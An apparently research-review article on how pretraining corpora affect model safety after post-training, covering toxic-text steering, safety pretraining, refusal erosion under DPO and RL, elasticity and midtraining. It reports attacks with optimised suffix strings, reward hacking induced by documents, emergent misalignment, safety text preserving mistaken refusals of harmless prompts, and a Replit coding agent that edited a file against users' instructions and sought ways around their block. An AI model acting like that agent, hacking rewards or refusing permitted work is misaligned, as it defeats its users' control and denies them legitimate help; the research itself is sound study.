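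Without treatment, the toxic arm scores 8 points worse than the clean arm on one test and 15 points worse on the other. After every treatment, it scores better than the clean arm on both. Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal for text about misbehaving AI.

The reversal is only about 2 points after SFT, which could easily be chance with two runs per arm, but after DPO it is 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. The team chose the 10% arm because it did best under steering, which tends to overstate its advantage. The DPO result doesn't depend on that choice, because the arms with 5%, 15% and 20% of 4chan text also beat the clean arm on both tests after DPO.

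The prompt row is perhaps the most surprising, because a short instruction reverses the order without any further training. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction nearly halved the toxic arm's score but only moved the clean arm's from 31.2 to 31.0. A likely reason is that a model has to recognise toxic text before it can follow an instruction to avoid it. The reversal also means that these base models have no single ranking by toxicity.

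Steering needs a more careful comparison because the same strength did more general damage to the toxic arm. The toxic arm still does better on ToxiGen. With weak steering, it scores 16.3 at an error of 2.65, both lower than the clean arm's 19.8 and 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage mostly disappears at higher strengths, where it reaches 14.3 at an error of 2.85 and the clean arm reaches 13.3 at 2.88.

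Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack worked on about 80% of requests in both arms. With strong steering, it worked on 46% in the clean arm and 38.5% in the toxic arm. The test used 200 requests, so the 7.5-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between the arms.

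The toxic arms had more training tokens than the clean arm, and the extra tokens were forum posts, which differ from web pages in many ways besides toxicity. The study lacks a control arm with the same amount of polite forum conversation, which would show whether the abuse itself mattered. A couple of billion extra tokens alone seem unlikely to produce a 17-point reversal, but training on conversational text might help a model respond to prompts and preference training.

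### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Many researchers think that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, a situation known as superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

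E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it coincides with another. Suppose someone pushes the activations a distance α away from toxicity. The component along another feature j then changes by α times the overlap between the two directions. If the overlap is 0.8, most of the push also lands on the other feature, and the model may lose something useful. A rare concept is supposedly more likely to share its direction with something else, so removing nearly all toxic text would make toxicity harder to target.

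The researchers first tested this on a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations, trained on sequences from three artificial sources that together defined 12 features. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least 0.43. The researchers made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models at each setting. When the source was very rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, those features' entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

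The team trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell toxic from harmless text using the activations of each attention head in the Olmo models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, and more of them were highly accurate. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the 4chan model and about 6 in the clean model.

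This supports the first half of the explanation, that toxic text makes toxicity easier to read from the activations. The evidence is weaker for the second half, that toxicity also becomes less entangled with other features. A probe can classify text accurately along a direction that still overlaps with many others, and the team measured overlap only in the tiny models. If toxicity were less entangled in the toxic arm, the simplest expectation is that steering would do less damage there, but strong steering raised that arm's prediction error by 0.61, against 0.28 in the clean arm. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same nominal strength may amount to a larger push in the toxic arm.

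With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the pretraining data. It rose at higher proportions, even though the models kept getting better at detecting toxic text. Something other than separability must therefore matter at those proportions, perhaps a stronger tendency to produce toxic text that steering has to overcome.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

A corpus can also teach a model about harmful things while containing little of the original harmful text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Classifiers gave the web pages a risk score from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation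 in which a parent explains racism to a child. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and the team turned these dialogues into moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

Some models were also trained with a harmfulness tag, a special token inserted at 5% of positions in unsafe passages. Developers can use the tag to steer the finished model away from text that the model associates with harm.

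All the models then went through instruction tuning, a form of SFT, on chat data that included refusals. After that, they went through benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The team measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

Before instruction tuning, the rate was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. After instruction tuning, Maini and colleagues describe the rate as close to zero for every model. After the mathematics training, it was 38.8% for the standard model and about 8% for the best safety-pretrained model. Testing only after instruction tuning would therefore have suggested that the corpus made no difference.

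"Close to zero" may slightly understate the standard model's rate before the mathematics training. The team also write that this rate nearly quadrupled during the training, which would put it near 10% beforehand. The fall from 44% to 38.8% does not measure how much one model improved, because the base models were tested on unfinished harmful texts instead of chat requests.

The next table shows how the different kinds of text contributed. All rates are from after the mathematics training.

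| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Removing all risky pages made the final model slightly worse than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues argue that a model with no experience of unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which fits the finding that the clean Olmo model was harder to detoxify. The 5-point gap is small for a comparison between individual training runs, however. The safer conclusion is that filtering alone did not help. (Filtering out dangerous biology has a different purpose, which is to leave the model ignorant.)

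Loss of general ability doesn't explain the differences. The unfiltered, filtered, rewritten and full-text versions averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine standard benchmarks.

Rewritten pages seem to have brought the largest gain, although the team credit moral lessons with it. Adding rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals lowered it by a further 8.5 and moral lessons by another 5.1. These contributions depend on the order in which the team added the text, so moral lessons might have lowered the rate more if they had come first, when it was higher.

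It is hard to attribute the whole improvement to pretraining, because post-training was not quite identical across the models in the table. The tagged models also received some tagged examples during instruction tuning. When the team added tags only in instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%. This suggests that tags in instruction tuning are not enough by themselves, though that model and the one pretrained with tags probably also differed in their other pretraining text.

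The refusals are a more basic problem because they are conversations between a user and an assistant, much like ordinary safety training data. The safety-pretrained models were therefore trained on far more examples of refusing than the standard model. To test whether the timing matters, researchers would have to train the standard model on an equal amount of refusal text after pretraining. Even without that test, the comparison is useful in practice because it shows whether changing the corpus helps when the rest of training stays the same.

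Removing all harmful text from a corpus might not make a model safe, because the model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Beyond Safe Data* (ICML 2026), regularly inserted short comments on the safety of the preceding text into the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. This made attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, less successful. In an artificial medical world with an exact definition of safety, the comments were better than filtering or rewriting at stopping models from acting on unsafe conclusions they had drawn from safe data.

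### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of text to study timing. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One arm included the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Two others used only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a fourth used only safe text throughout. They tested each arm as a base model, after instruction tuning, and again after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

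They also generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most probable, with more probable tokens chosen more often. SafeBeam keeps ten partial answers and considers extensions of each. It calculates the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next after each extension, discards the half for which this probability is highest, and keeps the ten most probable of the rest.

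The paper presents the attack success rates as curves, and the table gives the start times that came out safest.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

On the first three tests, the ranking of the arms is fairly stable across the stages of training. The earliest start is always best under SafeBeam, and a start at 20% is always best under ordinary sampling, so testing the base models would have identified the best arm in both cases. A start at 60% is among the best choices only until the mathematics training. This could be because safety behaviour learned late is easier to erase, a possibility that Sam and colleagues raise at the outset.

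The two decoding methods probably work best with different start times because they rely on different things the model has learned. SafeBeam works only if the model assigns the tag a high probability after harmful text and a low one after harmless text. The model learns this from tagged examples, and an earlier start provides more of them. Probes support this explanation, since the model trained with tags from the start had the clearest separation between safe and harmful text in its final layer. Ordinary sampling doesn't directly use the tag's probability. The team suggest, but did not test, that with ordinary sampling a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, because very early safety text could teach it shallow rules before it has learned about the subject.

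The results for optimised attack strings fit the account less well. Under SafeBeam, starting at 20% or 60% protected against them much better than starting at 0%, even though starting at 0% gave the best separation. The team call this surprising.

Starting earlier did not make the models much less willing to help. On harmless requests under ordinary sampling, the early-start models complied slightly more often. Under SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful.

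A bigger problem for interpretation is that arms starting later also receive less safety text. If the mixture stays the same once it begins, the four arms train on it for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens, so start time exactly determines how much safety text an arm receives. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more safety text did not consistently give safer models.

The reply rules out only the simplest version of the objection, in which more safety text is always better. A dose can also be too large, as the steering results for 4chan text suggest, and an ideal dose in the middle would produce the same pattern under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam, the largest dose gives the best results on the first three tests, so the amount of text could explain all of those results. To separate the effects of amount and timing, one arm could be trained on the safety mixture for the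 first 40% of pretraining and on safe text afterwards. It would receive as much safety text as the arm that starts at 60%, but at the opposite end of training. Another arm could start at 60% with a mixture two and a half times as concentrated, which would match the dose of the arm that starts at 0%.

The smaller differences could also be due to chance. The error bands for the attack rates under ordinary sampling come from generating five sets of answers with each model, not from repeating the pretraining, which takes 32 high-end GPUs most of a week per run.

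### Predicting the winner from the base model

Each study of harmful text compares only a few corpora. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about general ability, using 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. They made the versions by continuing to train one model for 100 billion tokens with different objectives, source mixtures, and ways of filtering or labelling documents. They then fine-tuned every version on commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether a score taken before fine-tuning predicted which version did better afterwards.

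The most common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text. Choosing by perplexity gave the right version only 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the task, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A score based on filling in missing stretches of text was right 61% to 70% of the time. The best single score was the base model's accuracy at answering questions with retrieved documents after seeing five worked examples, which was right 70% to 77% of the time.

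Perplexity may have failed partly because of which model versions were compared. Some had been trained to fill in missing text, which tends to help with later fine-tuning but provides less training in predicting the next token. Perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it would underrate these versions. It might do better when models share an objective and differ only in their corpus, as in the experiments on harmful text.

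The version that answered more accurately from memory before fine-tuning was also the better one at that task afterwards only 47% of the time. This resembles the result for toxicity, where ranking the base models by toxicity gave the wrong order.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five such scores, and it was right about 75% of the time. It was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs whose fine-tuned models differed most, but did little better than guessing for the fifth whose models differed least. A developer choosing between two similar corpora may therefore have to post-train a model pretrained on each to find out which is better.

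## Branches of one checkpoint, and differences that appear only in later training

Post-training a separate model for each candidate pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute, mostly because each model must first be pretrained. Researchers can avoid much of this pretraining by training one model part of the way, saving a checkpoint, and continuing from it several times with different text. The branches share their initial weights, all the data before the checkpoint, and any chance effects of the earlier training, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

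Lu and colleagues started from an existing checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six branches from it on another 500 million tokens each. This took 3 billion tokens in total, compared with about 297 billion to train six such models from scratch.

A fork can only test changes made after the checkpoint it starts from, and a checkpoint from another run, or from later in the same run, might respond differently to the same text.

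### Six endings to the same pretraining

The branches differ only in their final window, the last 500 million tokens before SFT. Four windows contain the web, mathematics and educational texts described earlier. The fifth contains prose about how AI models should behave, and the sixth contains safety text, which is mostly harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

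Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. The pairs reward general helpfulness, so any loss of refusals during DPO is a side effect.

Let R_b(θ) be the share of harmful requests in test set b that model θ refuses. Branch c has weights θ_c^S after SFT and θ_c^PT after the next stage. Its refusal erosion is

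E_b(c) = R_b(θ_c^S) − R_b(θ_c^PT),

and its protection, relative to the branch that ended on ordinary web text, is

P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c).

On XSTest's unsafe prompts, for example, refusal fell by 51.9 points in the web branch and 35.7 in the safety branch, so the protection is 51.9 − 35.7 = 16.2 points. This protection is the same quantity as the additive interaction between corpus and post-training.

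| Test set | Web branch loses | Safety branch loses | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Mean | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The figures exclude test prompts that also appear in the sources of the safety text. This matters mainly for BeaverTails, where 196 of 1,000 prompts overlapped.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average and the safety branch 88.2%. After DPO, the rates were 57.3% and 64.2%. The order reverses, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. A developer who compared the two models after SFT would have concluded that the final window made no difference to refusals, or that the safety text slightly reduced them.

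The mean of 8.2 points depends heavily on XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts but accounts for about two thirds of the total. Without it, the mean protection would be about 4 points. The six branches are also less well matched as a group than the web and safety branches are as a pair. A test for any difference among all six after SFT gives F = 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04 with three runs per branch), so some small differences probably existed before DPO.

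### Other kinds of later training

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other preference data, with reinforcement learning, and with Pythia-1B, a model from another family. The RL runs used GRPO with rewards for correct answers on two arithmetic tasks. One was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the other, Countdown, was to combine a few given numbers to reach a target.

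| Model and later training | Web branch loses | Safety branch loses | Safety loss as a share of web loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on AI-scored answers | 32.2 | 24.0 | 75% |
| OLMo, DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 75% |
| OLMo, GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 36% |
| OLMo, GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 58% |
| Pythia, DPO on AI-scored answers | 25.3 | 10.5 | 42% |

The safety branch lost less refusal in every row. The difference is only 2.3 points with the human votes, but that dataset is much smaller and removed less refusal from both branches. The safety text reduced the loss of refusal by a quarter in both DPO runs on OLMo.

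The two branches seem to learn about the same amount in the later stage, so the safety branch probably doesn't keep its refusals simply because it learns less. With RL, both branches started near zero on common divisors and reached 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, and on Countdown they reached 40.0% and 39.8%. In a check of one pair of DPO runs, the weights of the two branches had also moved by almost exactly the same amount.

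After SFT, the Pythia safety branch refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web branch refused 84.3%. The safety branch ended at 69.1% and the web branch at 59.0%. The safety branch's lower starting rate might help explain its smaller drop, but wouldn't alone explain why it finished 10 points ahead.

Each of these averages covers three runs that repeat SFT and the later training but not the final window, so the reported spread excludes any chance variation from that window's 500 million tokens.

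### What the text contains and when it comes

Extra training on the second web corpus or the mathematical pages did not protect refusals. The prose about how AI should behave had almost no overall effect, although it contains more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. The safety branch therefore probably had not just memorised the wording of refusals. Lu and colleagues conjecture that refusals are harder to erode when the model has learned them together with the harmful situation and the reasoning about it.

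The synthetic educational text fits this conjecture poorly, since text about school subjects presumably contains few harmful scenarios. Yet it gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench, and after DPO the branch's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety branch (p = 0.59). The effect depends on content, but the experiment hasn't identified which property of the content is responsible.

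A separate test compared two branches that each trained on 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, one with the safety text last and the other with it first. With safety text last, DPO reduced refusal on AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points, a mean of about 21. With safety text first, it reduced refusal by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, a mean of about 36, and this branch did no better than branches that never trained on safety text.

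Differences in learning rate may explain why an effect can outlast SFT yet disappear after 500 million tokens of web text. The final windows used a rate of 7.45×10⁻⁵, almost four times the SFT rate and about 150 times the DPO rate, so a second window could probably overwrite much more than the post-training did.

Protection also fades when the window is small compared with the training before it. The team forked OLMo at three points and used a 500-million-token window each time:

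| Tokens before the fork | Window as a share of them | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4,001 billion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The 9.1 differs from the earlier 8.2 because this series keeps the overlapping test prompts. The middle value is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds.

Both the size of the window and the amount of earlier training change down the table. After 4 trillion tokens the model is better trained, and its refusals are sturdier whatever text it is trained on last. Its web branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests and 84.7% of the unsafe XSTest requests after DPO, whereas the web branch from the 49-billion-token fork ended below 50% on XSTest. The safety text therefore had less loss to prevent at the later fork. To separate the two factors, another test kept the fork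 at 49 billion tokens and shrank the window. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, while one of 5 million gave almost none. Window size therefore matters even when the amount of earlier training is fixed, but this test can't show whether the effect depends on the window's size relative to earlier training or on its absolute number of tokens.

The distinction matters to developers because one per cent of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would be 59 billion tokens, while the safety corpus in these experiments has only 219 million.

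### What the extra refusals are worth

A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. The team also tested the branches on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline prompts that models often refuse by mistake. In one set of newly generated answers, the safety branch kept 13.5 points more of its refusals on these prompts than the web branch did, compared with 3.1 points more on AdvBench and 13.2 on XSTest. The safety text preserved mistaken refusals at least as well as justified ones, and Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a broad tendency to refuse. This side effect may be avoidable, because the two Pythia branches refused harmless prompts equally often after DPO (about 38%) while differing by 10 points on harmful ones.

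The refusal counts come from searching the first 300 characters of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", and a trained classifier agreed with this method on 97% to 99% of answers. The same classifier also rated how harmful the answers were, and it rated the safety branch's answers as at most slightly less harmful than the rest. This may be because a model with a billion parameters often gives a useless answer to a dangerous question even when it doesn't refuse.

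The finding that the final window changed how the models responded to later training still holds. But the 8 points measure how well a trained habit survived, so a developer can't read them as 8 fewer harmful answers per hundred requests.

### Removed, hidden or unmeasured

Two arms that differed before post-training may score the same after it for several reasons. Post-training may have removed the difference, leaving nothing in the weights that would make the models behave differently later. It may have hidden the difference, so that further training brings it out again. Or the models may still behave differently in ways the test cannot detect.

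The test is the easiest of these to check. At the 4-trillion-token fork, both branches refused nearly every AdvBench request even after DPO, so AdvBench could not have shown any protection there. XSTest could still have shown a difference, and the safety branch ended 4 points below the web branch on it, which makes the absence of protection more credible. A null result is also very weak evidence when the test is unstable. When Lu and colleagues tested for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), the ranking of the branches changed depending on whether they scored raw probabilities, probabilities in a chat format, or written answers.

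The models of Maini and colleagues are a less clear case. Their gap reappeared after training on school mathematics, which may have exposed a hidden difference. But both models' compliance rates were close to zero before that training, so a test with more persuasive requests might have shown a difference between them even then.

Even a refusal rate well away from 0% or 100% can hide a difference between models, because of how researchers count refusals. Lu and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, so a model that slightly prefers to refuse gets the same score as one that strongly prefers it. If z is the log-odds of refusing a given request, the model refuses when z is above 0. If DPO then lowers z by 2 on every request, a model with z = 1 stops refusing and a model with z = 3 still refuses, though both refused before. If the web and safety branches differed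 in this way after SFT, the difference was already present in their output probabilities, and the refusal count was too coarse to show it. Measuring those probabilities before DPO would show whether they did.

Researchers can also look inside the network. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses probes on a model's intermediate outputs to check whether features learned in pretraining remain after fine-tuning. Finding a feature would show that fine-tuning had not removed it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, since a probe can miss features that are present. Lu and colleagues' probe, based on a direction in the activations associated with refusal, did not cleanly separate their two main branches, although the branches later lost very different amounts of refusal.

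More training is thus the most direct way to find a hidden difference, but it cannot prove that a difference is gone. In the order experiment, the safety text that came first had no visible benefit under DPO, but another kind of training might have revealed one.

### Whether models spring back to their pretraining

If post-training only hides what pretraining taught, later training should tend to bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this is a general property of language models, which they call elasticity. They define a model as elastic if some simple procedure can return it close to its pre-alignment state with far less data than the alignment used. They divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return faster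 when trained in the opposite direction.

Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A piece of text to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Now imagine a model of limited size that has to compress three datasets with a single code: a large one D₁ for pretraining, a small one D₂ for alignment, and a still smaller one D₃ for later fine-tuning. The code relies on average probabilities, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size, and D₁ therefore dominates. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| be the ratio of the pretraining data to the alignment data, l = |D₃|/|D₂| the relative size of the later fine-tuning, and γ₁ and γ₂ the normalised compression rates for D₁ and D₂. The main theorem is that, for large k and small l,

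dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As fine-tuning data are added, the compression rate for the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data. For instance, the models of Tice and colleagues were trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and 4 billion in SFT, so k would be roughly 140.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the soft spring stretches more than the stiff one, and stiffness multiplied by stretch is the same for both. Here the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness, and the stretch is the change in D_KL, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the dataset:

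|D₁| · ΔD_KL(model ‖ D₁) ≈ |D₂| · ΔD_KL(model ‖ D₂), up to a constant.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities within every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which the team names as its main theoretical limitation. The paper is also inconsistent about signs. It defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the text treats a higher value as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that later fine-tuning improves the model's fit to both datasets. Readers therefore have to take the direction of the effect from the experiments.

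A more basic objection is that the argument depends only on the sizes of the three datasets, whereas real training goes through them in sequence, with different learning rates. In the order test of Lu and colleagues, the two corpora were the same size, yet swapping their order changed the loss of refusal by 15 points. Protection faded at later forks, which is closer to what the theorem would suggest, because the final window there was a smaller part of the whole.

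### The experiments on elasticity

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones (backwards). The backwards direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were below 0.001. With Llama2-7B on general instructions, the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards.

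The agreement is impressive, but it may have causes other than a pull towards pretraining. A later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier one's state and has seen more fine-tuning data, which could make the earlier answers easier for it to predict. The two directions also use different text, and one set of answers may be easier to predict.

The rebound experiments bear more directly on hidden differences. The team fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but a small amount of negative training made their scores fall faster, and they ended with worse scores than models with less positive training. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared on film reviews when the team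 trained on negative examples first.

A high-scoring model has further to fall, which could explain why it drops faster but not why it finishes lower. Simple forgetting therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result. It is harder to say whether the models are reverting to their pretraining behavior, because the second round of data pushed them in a definite direction. A model trained on unsafe answers would become less safe whether or not it was reverting. Benign fine-tuning, as used by Maini and colleagues, is a cleaner test because mathematics problems don't reward unsafe answers.

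Rebound was stronger in larger models, across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama checkpoints that had trained on more text. Ji and colleagues read this as a sign that elasticity grows with scale. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so they would be expected to respond faster to negative data anyway. None of these experiments compares models pretrained on different content, since the TinyLlama checkpoints come from different points in a single run. The results support the idea that alignment training is easy to undo, but they are only indirect evidence about whether the effects of a particular pretraining corpus will be visible after post-training.

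Tice and colleagues, who cite elasticity as a reason to expect pretraining to have lasting effects, did have such models. The gap between their arms was visible before further training on harmless data and survived it, so the result shows that an existing difference can persist but not that later training can expose a hidden one.

Documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the alignment arm's pretraining text, so if models fall back towards their pretraining, as the spring model suggests, all the arms would fall back towards nearly the same behavior. The harmful data may also have been strong enough to overwhelm any difference between the arms. The result is some evidence against the idea that alignment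 documents give general protection, but it leaves open whether they would slow down a milder attack.

### Mixing the target data into pretraining

If what a model learns in pretraining is harder to dislodge, developers could include some of their post-training data in pretraining. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested this with specialised knowledge. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 5% came from a collection of about 300 million tokens on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, the model went through the collection about 33 times. All the models then trained on the collection alone until their error on held-out examples stopped falling, so the models without early exposure got as many passes as improved their results.

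Early exposure still lowered the final error, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but on music the ordinary method needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to match it. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it.

The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues explain that these models began fine-tuning with a lower error on the specialist text, so they had to change less to learn it. A model that trains only on a small collection soon starts to memorise it, and mixing in general text during pretraining slows this down. Mixing general text into fine-tuning instead helped somewhat, but did not fully make up for the lack of early exposure.

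Adding the music data early is not always better. With only 30 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the text so often that the models overfitted, and the team got better results by taking a checkpoint at 180 billion tokens and adding the music only in the last 20 billion. With 3 million tokens, the models overfitted even when the music was added late. The best share of music also fell, from 10% in runs of under 30 billion tokens to 2% in runs beyond about 240 billion.

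These differences were visible as soon as fine-tuning ended. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found one that appeared only after a further stage of training. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, adding anywhere from none to all of a music dataset. They then trained each model on the music data until it stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry. All the models predicted music about equally well after the music stage, but after the chemistry stage, the models pretrained on more of the music data predicted music better.

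Those models had also seen more music in total. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass through the music data and varied only how much of it came in pretraining. Models that saw more of the music in pretraining had less left for the dedicated stage and were worse at music when that stage ended, but they retained more after the chemistry fine-tuning. The team conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. But they also report that retention kept improving as the early share rose, which taken alone would favour putting all the music in pretraining. A compromise makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the later fine-tuning.

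The effect extended beyond music and chemistry. It appeared in four combinations of training data, two of which used instruction following as the skill to be retained, and the team found a similar pattern with a 1-billion-parameter model. They also varied the learning rate of the last stage and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The models with early exposure still retained more of the old skill, so their advantage didn't come merely from learning less of the new task.

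### Why early exposure might last

Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple two-layer linear network. In this network, a task splits into separate components, each with its own strength. Some components are the same for all tasks, and others conflict between tasks. The rest matter only for the target skill, not for general pretraining or the later fine-tuning.

A network of this kind learns strong components first and leaves very weak ones near zero. If a component has strength β in the target data, and those data make up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength is αβ. When β is large, even a small α can raise αβ above the threshold for learning the component. If pretraining includes no target data, α is 0 and the network never learns the component.

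Post-training can't easily repair this. The network represents each component as a product of two weights, w₁w₂, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so when both are zero, neither changes. The network then has to learn the target skill by altering the components on which tasks conflict, and later fine-tuning overwrites those. With early exposure, part of the skill is stored in components that the later data never activate, so that part is retained.

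This would explain why some models look alike after post-training and then diverge, since they reach the same score through different internal mechanisms. But much of the conclusion depends on the theory's assumptions. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, and the theory assumes that later fine-tuning doesn't change the specialised components. The order test of Lu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that last assumption, because 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to cancel the benefit of the safety text, even though such text has little to do with harmful requests.

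The two findings don't strictly conflict. Data mixed into pretraining is spread out, so the model can keep training on it until the end, whereas the safety text that came first ended before the web text began. Feng and colleagues also measured a different outcome, prediction error after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and did not test preference optimisation or RL. The refusal experiments measured behaviour after both SFT and preference optimisation. A direct comparison would use the same amount of safety text in two arms, spread thinly through pretraining in one and saved for the final window in the other, followed by the same SFT and DPO.

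## Midtraining followed by a developer's own post-training

The experiments described so far used small models and short post-training recipes. Large AI companies post-train their assistants for much longer, which might erase what a model learned from a few hundred million tokens of documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each trained their own models on such documents and reached different conclusions.

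### The argument that post-training dominates

Some readers of *AI 2027* told its writers that publishing stories about hostile AI could help bring it about. AI Futures Project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more.

They point first to existing chatbots. Claude 4, Anthropic's model family at the time, mostly acted like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It even seemed to share the company's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most internet text doesn't reflect. Its unintended habits, such as sycophancy, also looked more like behavior that post-training had rewarded than behavior it had read about.

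They also expect reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and computer tasks to grow, and think practice at hard problems will teach models to pursue success and power. As an early sign, they cite a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to, then looked for ways around the block the users put in place. They quote an estimate that this kind of training will grow from between 1% and 10% of compute to half by 2026. They concede that they know of no formal argument linking a stage's share of compute to its share of influence on values.

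In 2025 work at Anthropic, Hu trained Claude on invented documents that said either that Claude constantly hacks its rewards or that it never does. The model trained on documents saying that it does hacked its rewards more. Some of this tendency remained after RL that taught only answer format, but it fell steeply after every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour.

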